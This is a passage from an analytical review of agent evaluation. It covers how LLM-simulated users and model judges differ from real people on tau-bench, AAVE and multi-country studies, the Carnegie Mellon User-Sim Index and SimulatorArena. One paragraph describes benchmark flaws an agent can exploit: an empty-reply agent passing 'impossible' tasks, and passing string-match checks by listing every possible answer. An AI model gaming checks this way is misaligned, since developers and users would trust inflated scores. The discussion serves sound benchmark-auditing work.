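The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. In the other three countries, where all participants were aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded with 46.2 per cent of people in India (ECE 18.9), 43.5 per cent in Kenya (15.6) and 43.7 per cent in Nigeria (17.6). The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

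Dialect itself may not be the cause. The researchers recruited White participants who described their everyday English as mostly standard and Black participants who described theirs as mostly AAVE, so any other difference between those groups could contribute. They also classified participants by these descriptions, not by the messages participants typed. Some conversations may have gone wrong in the details of the agent's actions. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0 per cent of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2 per cent of those with speakers of Standard American English.

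A single simulated score can therefore be about right for one group and badly inflated for another. The simulated average of 50 per cent almost equals the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English, and their ECE of 11.7 is not far above the roughly 9 that noise alone would produce. For AAVE speakers, the same 50 per cent is nearly 11 points too high. A company whose customers resemble the AAVE speakers would overestimate its agent by about as much as in the 12-point example.

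Seshadri and colleagues tried to close such gaps by giving the simulated user a typical first name and a home city. The ECE fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones and hardly changed for Nigerian ones. Because they also re-sorted the tasks into levels each time, some of these changes are probably noise too.

### Who caused the failures

Conversations with people and with simulated users both lasted around 15 turns, and both kinds of user wrote about a dozen words at a time. But the simulated users were about twice as polite and asked about twice as many questions. They said "please", "thank you" or something similar in 39.2 per cent of their turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for people. They asked questions in 18.8 per cent of turns, compared with 9.8 per cent for people overall and 4.3 per cent for Nigerian participants.

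The causes of failure differed more. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, with the same mix of task difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| User | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

If these shares hold for failures in general, the agent alone causes about 24 failures per 100 conversations with simulated users and 13 per 100 with people. The user alone causes about 20 per 100 with simulated users and 34 per 100 with people. A developer who studies only simulated failures would see mostly agent errors and miss how often an agent has to handle a vague, mistaken or incomplete request.

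The participants were playing customers from a written script, which probably affects the 34. A participant can overlook the sentence about the garden hose, but a customer who owns the hose is unlikely to forget why they got in touch. On the other hand, real customers often haven't decided what they want, while the participants' instructions settled nearly every choice. The true human baseline could therefore be above or below 45.2 per cent.

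### When the simulated user makes the task unwinnable

By the same count, simulated users caused 18 of the 45 failures in simulation. Their mistakes lower an agent's score, so they work against the inflation that easy users cause.

Barres and colleagues counted these mistakes by hand in τ²-bench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and user. They found critical mistakes, meaning those that prevented the agent from completing the task, in 12 per cent of retail conversations, 13 per cent of airline and 6 per cent of telecom. In one retail case, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated user confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the change. In an airline case, the simulated user was supposed to ask for a human agent if its outbound flight was unavailable, but went ahead with a different booking.

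The GPT-4.1 agent scored 74 per cent on the retail tasks. If 12 per cent of its conversations were unwinnable, it succeeded in about 84 per cent of the others, so the simulated user's mistakes lowered its score by about 10 points. This estimate is rough because the 12 per cent comes from only six conversations.

*J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench by Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), reports much higher error rates. They tested three models as the simulated user with three agents, and a model judge found user errors that affected the result (critical errors) in 18.3 to 52.3 per cent of conversations. These rates are not comparable with the 12 per cent, because an error can affect the result without making the task impossible. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and user, the judge found critical errors in 23.9 per cent of conversations, yet in the main evaluation that agent failed in only about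 10 per cent of its trials. If the two sets of conversations are similar, the agent succeeded in more than half of the conversations with supposedly critical errors.

In retail, the GLM-5.2 agent failed 63 of 342 trials, and a model judge attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and 4 to the benchmark itself. Most of the user's errors were ending the conversation too early, as in Barres and colleagues' example. Yano and colleagues then gave the simulated user its general guidelines in English, while it still spoke Japanese with the agent. Failures attributed to the user fell from 36 to 12, and the agent's success rate rose from 81.6 to 89.2 per cent. Three of the four other agents also improved, and the fourth succeeded in one fewer trial. Because the agents and tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that the simulated user's mistakes had been lowering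 scores.

Some errors in *J-tau* had nothing to do with the user. About 10 per cent of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the instructions did not specify which payment card to use and the checker accepted only one. Such tasks lower the scores of good agents. The original scoring code raised the scores of weak agents by leaving out trials in which the agent kept returning empty or malformed output. When Yano and colleagues counted these trials as failures, the airline score of the small model Qwen3.5-4B fell from 93.3 to 28.7 per cent.

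One way to prevent errors by the simulated user is to give it less to do. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in which an agent operates simulated versions of everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify, and must sometimes consult its user. The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers. It decides whether the agent's question matches one on the list, then either gives the answer in its own words or deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of its replies by hand and found 4 (1.3 per cent) wrong.

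That rate of 1.3 per cent is per reply, whereas Barres and colleagues counted conversations that contained an error. A τ-bench user writes about eight messages, so at that rate about 10 per cent of conversations would contain a mistake. This is well below the 40 per cent of τ²-bench retail conversations that contained a user error, whether critical or harmless. The agent's score still depended somewhat on which model simulated the user. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 39.2 per cent of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 44.5 per cent with GPT-5.

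The restricted user is this reliable because it leaves out most of what real customers do. It does not raise new requests, change its mind unprompted or stop before the agent is finished. Chen and colleagues checked whether a person with the same knowledge would reply similarly, which is a narrower question than whether real users behave this way.

Correcting a simulated user's mistakes can widen the behavioural gap. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated users alone spoiled about 20 of every 100 conversations. If they had made no mistakes and the agent had succeeded in all 20, the simulated average would have risen from 50 to about 70 per cent, while success with US participants would have stayed at 45.2 per cent. These unwinnable conversations are a defect in the benchmark, but they lower the simulated average and so offset some of the failures that only people cause.

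## The Carnegie Mellon study: 451 people take the simulated user's place

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in which people played the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, retail and airline, and then rated the agent. The study by Seshadri and colleagues used 18 retail tasks and did not ask participants whether the agent had helped them.

The researchers recruited 451 participants in the United States, aged 18 to 80, in three separate groups. Each group worked through the full set of tasks, which gave 495 conversations in total. Participants read the customer's instruction beside a chat window, typed the customer's messages and ended the conversation with a stop command. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers: 18 proprietary models, nine open models and four specialised models trained to imitate users or human behaviour.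 The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout the main experiment. The researchers also measured how much the three groups of people differed from one another, since one could not expect a simulated user to match people more closely than one group matches another.

### Four dimensions of behaviour

Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted features of the users' messages and grouped them into four dimensions. *Communication style* includes message length, very short turns and polite phrases. *Information pattern* covers how early and how densely the user supplies details such as order numbers. *Clarification* includes hedging, expressions of certainty and the types of question users ask. *Error reaction* includes frustration, accusations and switches to a different request.

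They compared simulated users with people using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap. For a single feature with an average of *M* for the simulated user and *H* for people, it is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

The score is 1 if the averages are equal and approaches 0 as one becomes much larger than the other. GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0 per cent of its turns and people used one in 15.3 per cent of theirs, so the score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 0.48. The other scores in this table are calculated with the same formula. UserLM-8B is one of the specialised models.

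| Feature | Simulated user | People | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of fewer than three words | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% | 0.07 |
| Turns with a polite phrase | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | 0.48 |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 7.3% | 0.67 |
| Turns that switch to another request | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 8.4% | 0.61 |
| Turns that express certainty | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) | 1.0% | 0.17 |
| Email addresses, order numbers and similar identifiers per turn | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 2.6 | 0.70 |

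One retail task shows how these habits affect a conversation. A customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. The agent found the order at once, and the conversation took 3 turns. The person playing the customer gave the same name and zip code but typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to identify the account and asked again, and the conversation took 8 turns. Much of the extra work came from the agent's trouble with a terse reply, a weakness that did not show up when GPT-4o answered in full sentences.

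The counts are crude because they come from lists of words and patterns. "Sorry" counts as polite, so a person who objects "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation" adds to the politeness score. "Instead" counts as a sign that the user has changed strategy, even in one participant's opening request for the same luggage set "just in red instead", when nothing had gone wrong yet. Such mistakes can't explain the large differences in the table, and the count of short turns doesn't depend on a word list. Small differences between two models on a single dimension are less reliable.

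Deciding what counts as an error is harder still. In an airline task, a participant named a reservation, the agent opened it, and the participant replied that it was the wrong one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues present this as a typical human reaction to an agent's mistake, but the agent had opened the reservation the participant asked for. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, later reused most of the human conversations and sorted the failures by cause. They print what appears to be the same exchange, but as an example of an error by a simulated user.

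### The User-Sim Index

The *User-Sim Index* is the unweighted average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover the behavioural dimensions. The fifth measures how closely a model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's. The sixth is 100 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap across difficulty levels between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users.

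| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Survey agreement | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| 100 − ECE | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **60.3** |

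DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. When one group of people was compared with the others, it scored 92.7. Most models scored lowest on communication style. Newer and more capable models were often less like people. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less like a person than most of the models did, yet the agent's success with it matched success with people as closely as two groups of people matched each other. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest index among proprietary models, 73.5, but one of the largest ECEs, 17.2 points. Across the 27 general-purpose models, the correlation between the average of the four behavioural scores and the ECE is only 0.03. Some of that is noise, since even groups of people differ by 8.1 points of ECE. But a team that picks its simulated user by the index has little reason to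 expect a more accurate success rate.

Later simulators score higher on the index but still fall short of people. *MIMESIS* (2026) leaves out the survey component. On the remaining five, its trained simulator, with 9 billion parameters, scores 80.2, Osim-8B, the user model from *OdysSim* (2026), scores 80.4, and people score 91.8. GPT-5.5 scores 76.7, barely above the 76.4 that DeepSeek-V3.1's original scores would give without the survey component. Training on human behaviour has therefore helped, while using a newer general-purpose model has brought almost no improvement.

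A simple change can also raise a simulated user's score. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tested four fixed behaviour programs for the simulated user. "Fragment" raised the retail index from the default 72.0 to 79.6, while "Emotional" lowered it to 66.6. If "Fragment" makes the user write in fragments, as its name suggests, the gain is unsurprising, because nearly a third of people's turns have fewer than three words. The gain is little evidence that the simulated customer wants, forgets or misunderstands the same things as a real one.

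### How much easier the simulated users were

The GPT-5.2 agent earned a reward from the rule-based checker in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and its highest rate was 77.8 per cent, an inflation of 14.2 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". They say simulated users volunteer the relevant facts, tolerate the agent's errors and never become really annoyed, so the agent rarely has to deal with the vagueness and impatience that make customer service difficult.

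The 14.2-point gap is the most extreme case. A simulated user cannot change the overall success rate by more than its ECE, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the overall rate but add up in the ECE. For 16 of the 31 models, the ECE was 12.3 points or less. Only six of the 27 general-purpose models had an ECE large enough for a 14.2-point gap, and underestimates can also produce a high ECE. The 12-point behavioural gap in the earlier examples is therefore realistic, but near the top of the range for a typical simulated user.

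Two features of the human data affect this comparison. The participants were acting out a script, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, and had no money of their own at stake. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also kept only the conversations that passed a quality filter. GPT-5 read each conversation and the participant's survey, then scored whether the person had followed the instructions with reasonable effort, invented no facts and written like a human.

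One of the researchers checked this filter against 51 conversations labelled by hand:

| | Researcher: good | Researcher: poor |
|---|---|---|
| Filter kept | 34 | 2 |
| Filter rejected | 6 | 9 |

The filter, itself a model judge, accepted 85 per cent of the good conversations and 18 per cent of the poor ones. It probably removed participants who misread the task or gave up, which would raise the human baseline and make the behavioural gap look smaller. It could also have removed people whose messages sounded like a language model's, which would make the difference in style look larger. Nobody has published the success rate for the rejected conversations, so the size of either effect is unknown.

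### Simulated users that lower the score

The agent's success rate fell below the human baseline with all four specialised models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-play instructions, rather than to their behaving more like real, difficult customers. They point out that the index was also low for these models, from 46.9 to 67.2. UserLM-8B sometimes began a conversation as if it were the customer service agent.

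Kantharuban and Mueller's results support this explanation. They ran GPT-5.2 on the same kinds of task and used a language model, with a researcher's review, to attribute each failure to the agent, the user or the test environment. With UserLM-8B as the user, the agent succeeded in only 22 per cent of conversations, and the user caused 75 per cent of the failures. In one of their failed conversations, a simulated customer never mentioned its order. Instead, it said it would type commands as if at a Linux terminal, then asked for a biography of a figure skater.

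The same data complicate the "easy mode" finding, because two of the three general-purpose models that they tried without a persona also lowered the score. From their published rates one can work out roughly how 100 conversations of each kind ended:

| User | Success | Agent at fault | User at fault | Environment at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
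| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 35 | 21 | 4 |

The success rate with human users is 61 per cent here instead of 63.6, partly because Kantharuban and Mueller used 483 of the 495 conversations and gave the airline and retail tasks equal weight. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulated user, the rate was 9 points higher. With each of the other two models it was only 40 per cent, but for different reasons. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, nearly half of the conversations failed because of the environment, a category that includes running out of turns. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent made many more mistakes and the simulated user made more too. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a test was demanding or had a faulty setup.

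Kantharuban and Mueller blame people for 8 failures in 100, far fewer than the 34 that Seshadri and colleagues found. The two studies define user error differently. Kantharuban and Mueller count cases where the user stops too early, abandons the task or contradicts the instruction, so a failure to handle a vague request would usually count as the agent's error. The quality filter probably also lowered their figure, because it removed participants who strayed from their instructions, and those are the people most likely to cause a failure.

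### Persona prompts did not help

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to remedy this by giving the simulated user a persona prompt that described a more human customer, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Kantharuban and Mueller found that personas could also move the agent's success rate further from its rate with human users. They tested PPol, which evolves a program for writing personas and selects for realistic behaviour. With PPol, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 0.89 on a measure of human-like behaviour, the highest of any method they tried. But the agent's success rate fell from 40 to 27 per cent, and the simulated user was at fault in 88 per cent of the failures. With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol lowered the success rate from 70 to 39 per cent. The rate with human users was 61 per cent, so the simulation went from 9 points too high to 22 points too low.

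The human-likeness measure in that comparison favours PPol, which optimises for the same list of behaviours, but the drop in success does not depend on that measure. Success probably drops because a persona adds instructions to a prompt that already contains a detailed task. Most curt, distracted people still remember what they came for, but a model told to be curt, distracted and forgetful may leave out the one detail the database check depends on.

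Kantharuban and Mueller's own method did better. It derives short written commands for the simulated user from recorded conversations and adds examples. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it reduced the error in the agent's success rate from 21 to 12 points, although the estimate went from too low to too high, at 73 per cent. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the success rate stayed at about 70 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 40 to 26 per cent, which increased the error.

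### Ratings by people and by models

After each conversation, participants answered a survey. The first question was whether the agent had completed the task, with five possible answers: no, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained; no, the task failed; partially; yes; and fully, beyond expectations. Other questions covered the agent's efficiency, the number of questions it asked and the effort of answering them, how human it felt, how smoothly the conversation went, its overall performance, and whether the participant would use it again.

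The models also filled in the survey. Zhou, Sun and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, but it rated task completion 0.15 points lower. The researchers report that other models generally showed a similar pattern, so the abstract's description of the models' feedback as "uniformly more positive" is too strong.

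Whether a judge is lenient depends on what the company asks it to assess. GPT-5.1's bias would slightly lower a score based on the share of completed tasks, but it would inflate a satisfaction rating a good deal.

The human ratings have their own weakness. Participants could see some of the agent's tool calls in the chat window, which few real customers can, but they had no stake in the outcome and no chance to discover a mistake later, as a customer would if a kettle went to the old address. They therefore had less reason than a real customer to doubt an agent that said the job was done.

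### When people and the checker disagree

The survey answers differed much more from the rule-based checker's results. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the checker rejected, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that the checker accepted.

With a success rate of 63.6 per cent, the checker accepted about 315 of the 495 conversations and rejected about 180. The two percentages then imply roughly these counts:

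| | Checker accepted | Checker rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 211 | 127 |
| People: not a full success | 104 | 53 |

If people's opinion is the standard, the checker has a true-accept rate of 211/338, or 0.62, and a false-accept rate of 104/157, or 0.66, so it accepts failures slightly more often than successes. The overall success rates are still close, at about 68 per cent according to people and 64 per cent according to the checker, even though the two disagree about 231 of the 495 conversations.

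These counts probably make the checker look worse than it is. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. Participants could mark these cases "no, because of a policy", and 81 per cent of the conversations they marked this way earned a reward. If the 33 per cent includes these refusals, some of the apparent false accepts are correct. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues treated policy refusals as a separate category, the association between people's verdicts and the reward was still weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's ratings of the agent's efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same whether or not the checker accepted the conversation.

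Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that strict rules fail to capture what people regard as success. The opposing view is that a customer's satisfaction is the wrong standard. On that view, the participants in the 127 conversations in the upper right of the table left satisfied although the task had failed. That would be a satisfied-but-failed rate of 127/338, or 38 per cent, with real people. The data fit both views, and nobody has reread the 127 conversations to separate acceptable alternatives from mistakes that the participants missed.

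An earlier audit found objective errors in the checker. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used benchmarks for agents and tested suspected flaws by experiment. For τ-bench, they built an agent that returned only empty replies. It scored 6.0 per cent on the retail tasks and 38 per cent on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.

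The empty agent succeeds on tasks that are meant to be impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. In Yao and colleagues' database check, the correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes, as does one that reads the policy and explains the refusal. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of *task validity*, which requires that an agent can pass a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. They distinguish task validity from *outcome validity*, which requires that a positive result means the agent succeeded.

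On the full set of 165 tasks, the empty agent would pass about 19 airline tasks and 7 retail ones, or 16 per cent in total. That is the effective minimum score on the test, where GPT-5.2 scored 63.6 with people. The problem also affects comparisons between users. If a confused conversation breaks down before the agent changes anything, the agent still gets the point on an impossible task but loses it on a possible one. A test with many impossible tasks therefore understates how much difficult users lower the agent's score, and the airline set has far more of these tasks than the retail set.

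Zhu and colleagues also warn about checks that search an agent's reply for a particular string, as τ-bench does for the information that customers need. An agent could pass such a check by listing every possible answer. This would inflate the score whether a person or a model played the customer, so it belongs to the evaluative gap even though no language model judges the reply.

### Whether the two gaps compound

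In the first version of their paper, Zhou, Sun and colleagues called the two gaps "distinct but compounding". They reasoned that unrealistic users produce conversations unlike those in real use, and that an unreliable judge then scores the agent inaccurately in those conversations. This describes the order in which the errors enter the score, but not whether the combined error is larger or smaller than the sum of its parts, which the joint term measures.

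Measuring the joint term requires trusted verdicts on both real and simulated conversations, but the study has people's verdicts only on the conversations they took part in. The model judges appear to have rated those same human conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues contrast GPT-5.1's ratings with the views of annotators who had interacted with the agent. When they reran five simulated users with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the survey-agreement scores of all five stayed the same, as expected if those scores did not depend on the simulated conversations.

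No person rated the models' simulated conversations, so the judge's errors on them would be unknown even if the models had rated them. The study therefore did not measure the joint term. Only the rule-based checker scored both kinds of conversation. The joint term is zero if the checker's verdicts are the standard, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, but if people's verdicts are the standard, the checker's accept rates on simulated conversations are missing.

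For task completion, the simulated users' and the judge's errors would partly cancel, because most general-purpose simulated users raised the agent's success rate while GPT-5.1's ratings were slightly too strict. For human-likeness and willingness to use the agent again, GPT-5.1's ratings were too generous even on conversations with real, sometimes irritated people. They could be more generous still on smooth, polite simulated conversations, but testing this would require people to rate a sample of those conversations with the same survey.

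## SimulatorArena: simulated ratings compared with 909 human-rated conversations

The best evidence for automatic testing comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which replaced both the human user and the human rater. The study collected 909 conversations between people and nine AI assistants, 450 about mathematics problems and 459 about writing a document. It then had simulated users hold matching conversations, asked a language model to rate them, and checked whether those ratings agreed with the human ratings of the originals.

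The 107 participants were crowd workers with more freedom than the people who followed τ-bench scripts. For tutoring, each looked in a bank of 1,000 problems and chose one they did not know how to solve, then worked through it with the assistant and submitted an answer. For writing, they picked an email, a blog post or a story, noted down some ideas and developed the text with the assistant. After either task, they rated the conversation from 1 to 10, and writers also rated the finished document. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes.

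### Building a simulated user from a real one

The simplest simulated user gets the task and an instruction to play a student or a writer. A second version first writes out a private thought about what to say. Dou and colleagues then added a profile of the real person, which GPT-4o extracted from that person's conversation in up to three parts:

- What the person knows or wants. For tutoring, GPT-4o lists the concepts needed for the problem and grades the student's grasp of each, from "knows well" to "struggling". For writing, it records preferences such as tone and formality.
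- How the person writes, including grammar, spelling and use of mathematical notation.
- How the person interacts, for instance how often they ask for clarification and how they respond to corrections.

To find useful traits, the researchers gave GPT-4o pairs of real and simulated conversations and asked it what distinguished them. The final lists have 29 style traits for tutoring and 28 for writing. The researchers also tried limiting the simulated user's messages to lengths between those of the real person's shortest and longest messages.

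Each simulated user talks to the same assistant about the same task as the person it imitates, and stops when it is satisfied or making no progress. An example in the paper shows what the profile changes. GPT-4 Turbo tutors a student who has to find how many ordered pairs of positive integers have a harmonic mean of 20. The real student wrote messages like "5 and 15?" and objected that two variables could not be the same number. The simulated student without a profile wrote long, polite paragraphs. When the tutor made an algebra mistake, this student went along with it, ended up with three wrong pairs, then thanked the tutor and said it was much more confident. With a profile of the real student's interaction style, the simulated student asked short questions, and this time the tutor led it to all nine correct pairs.

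### Scoring and comparing the conversations

GPT-4o also rates the finished conversations from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to use the user's feedback as a gauge of how helpful the assistant was. A lenient simulated user could therefore directly make the judge more lenient, since the grateful student with three wrong pairs gives the judge a reason to approve.

The researchers adjusted the human ratings for each participant's personal average and spread, so that generous and harsh raters would count equally. They then grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty level or document type (three of each), which gave 27 groups. They compared the groups' average human and simulated ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

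| Simulated user | Tutoring conversation | Writing conversation | Finished document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| With private thought | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Thought and length range | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Thought and interaction style | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Thought and full profile | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These correlations are high for such a cheap test. A simulated conversation with the best profile cost about 9 cents in tutoring and 10 cents in writing, compared with $5.33 and $6.50 for a human one, although someone must first pay for the real conversations that supply the profiles. In a later comparison of six simulators by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents most like real users did, though SimulatorArena's own measures detected only six of ten faults deliberately introduced into simulated users.

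The correlation is much lower for single conversations, at 0.36 for tutoring with interaction style and 0.33 for writing with the full profile. Much of this disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other. When two participants worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant, their conversation ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9 per cent of cases.

### How much the profiles helped

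In tutoring, adding interaction style raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77. In writing, the full profile raised it from 0.55 to 0.70, but the length range alone raised it just as much. Without either, the simulated writer's messages averaged 124 words, compared with 33 for people. Much of the problem may have been that its messages were too long.

The 0.77 is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from 11 designs tested on the same data. It is also based on only 27 groups, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

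Information from the human ratings may also leak into the profiles. GPT-4o writes each profile from a conversation with the same assistant that the simulated user will meet. If a poor assistant frustrated the person, the profile may describe a frustrated person. The simulated user may then complain whatever the assistant does, and the rater will lower the assistant's score. Simulated and human ratings would agree partly because the profile had recorded the person's opinion. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat this as a known fault in simulated users. Using one person's profile with a different assistant would show the size of the effect. This effect can't explain the whole gain, because a range of message lengths contains little information about satisfaction and still helped in both tasks.

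Profiles also did little to improve the ranking of whole assistants, the comparison that matters most to a developer. In tutoring, the rank correlation across the nine assistants was 0.97 without a profile and 0.88 with interaction style. In writing, it was only 0.22 without a profile and 0.37 with a full one, but people gave seven of the nine writing assistants averages between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven depended on small differences. The simulation did identify the weak writing assistants, and Pearson's correlation, which gives more weight to large differences, was 0.93 with the full profile.

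### Why a perfect ranking can hide inflation

Suppose three assistants actually succeed in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of conversations, and an automatic test adds 15 points to each, reporting scores of 65, 75 and 85. The order is unchanged and both kinds of correlation are 1, so a developer can still pick the best of the three. But if the minimum score for release is 72, the second and third assistants pass even though all three true success rates are below the minimum.

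A judge can rank assistants perfectly even if it inflates their scores by different amounts. The judge in the earlier examples, which accepts 95 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, would give the same assistants scores of 62.5, 69 and 75.5. This keeps them in the correct order, although the inflation falls from 12.5 points for the weakest assistant to 5.5 for the strongest.

Dou and colleagues report how simulated ratings correlate with human ratings, but not the average difference between them. They also adjust for each participant's average rating before the comparison, which removes the absolute level of the human ratings, so the correlations could not have revealed general inflation of any size.

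They do publish unadjusted averages elsewhere. In a separate experiment they used their best simulators to rate 18 assistants, with no human participants. At least six of these assistants are the same models that people had rated:

| Assistant | Tutoring, people | Tutoring, simulated | Writing, people | Writing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 8.53 | 9.04 |
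| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 8.63 | 8.98 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.49 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 8.67 | 8.82 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 5.92 | 5.57 |

In tutoring, the simulated ratings rank the six assistants in the same order as the human ratings but are 0.57 points higher on average. The difference ranges from −0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.00 for GPT-4o mini. In writing, the simulated ratings are higher for five of the six assistants.

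This comparison is rough because the people chose their own tasks, while the simulated users worked through a fixed set. On the scales for rating writing, a score of 3 or 4 is labeled "average" in the model's instructions but "poor" on the form people filled in. A model that followed its scale closely would therefore rate the same writing lower than people would, so the different wording does not explain the model's higher ratings.

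### The behavioural gap in tutoring

Tutoring is also scored on whether the student ends with the right answer. A model compares that answer with the known solution, which leaves little room for lenient judging. Any difference between real and simulated students in these results therefore comes mostly from how they behave.

Dou and colleagues report only how well the two sets of outcomes agree, as F1 scores. But the size of the gap can be worked out from these. Let *B* be the number of pairs in which the person and the simulated student were both right, *N* the number in which both were wrong, and *D* the number in which they differed. Then

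$$F_1(\text{correct}) = \frac{2B}{2B + D}, \qquad F_1(\text{incorrect}) = \frac{2N}{2N + D}$$

After the researchers removed conversations with a single exchange, 427 pairs remained. From the basic simulated student's two F1 scores, 0.793 and 0.498, we can calculate that the person and the simulated student were both right in 240 pairs, both wrong in 62, and only one of them was right in 125. People were right in 281 conversations, so only the person was right in 41 pairs and only the simulated student was right in 84. The simulated students were therefore right in 324 conversations.

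| Student | Right answers (per cent) | Difference from people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8 | |
| Basic instruction | 75.9 | +10.1 |
| With private thought | 72.8 | +7.0 |
| Thought and length range | 68.4 | +2.6 |
| Thought and full profile | 62.8 | −3.0 |
| Thought and interaction style | 61.1 | −4.7 |

Each difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The basic simulated student was clearly too successful, by almost the 12 points assumed in the earlier examples. One likely reason is that GPT-4o, which plays the student, can solve many of these problems and only imitates struggling. The profiles removed this inflation and may have overcorrected.

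The interaction-style design had the best correlation but not the smallest gap. A team that wanted to rank tutors would choose it, but the length range alone might give a better estimate of how many students would get the right answer.

The simulated student with interaction style had the same outcome as the person in 69 per cent of pairs. That is about as often as two people who took the same problem to the same tutor had the same outcome (about 65 per cent, from only 34 pairs).

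People sometimes give high ratings to tutoring conversations that do not lead to a right answer. Bodhwani and colleagues later examined a sample of SimulatorArena's tutoring conversations and found that 38.7 per cent of those that people had rated 8 or higher had failed in this way.

### Separating the simulated user from the rater

The main comparison is between simulated conversations rated by a model and human conversations rated by humans. It reflects the total error in the earlier decomposition, so a good correlation could arise because the simulated user and the model judge are both accurate or because their errors happen to cancel.

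One further test isolates the rater. GPT-4o also rated the original human conversations, so only the rater differed from the human condition:

| Rating | GPT-4o rates human conversations | GPT-4o rates simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversation | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Writing conversation | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Finished document | 0.83 | 0.81 |

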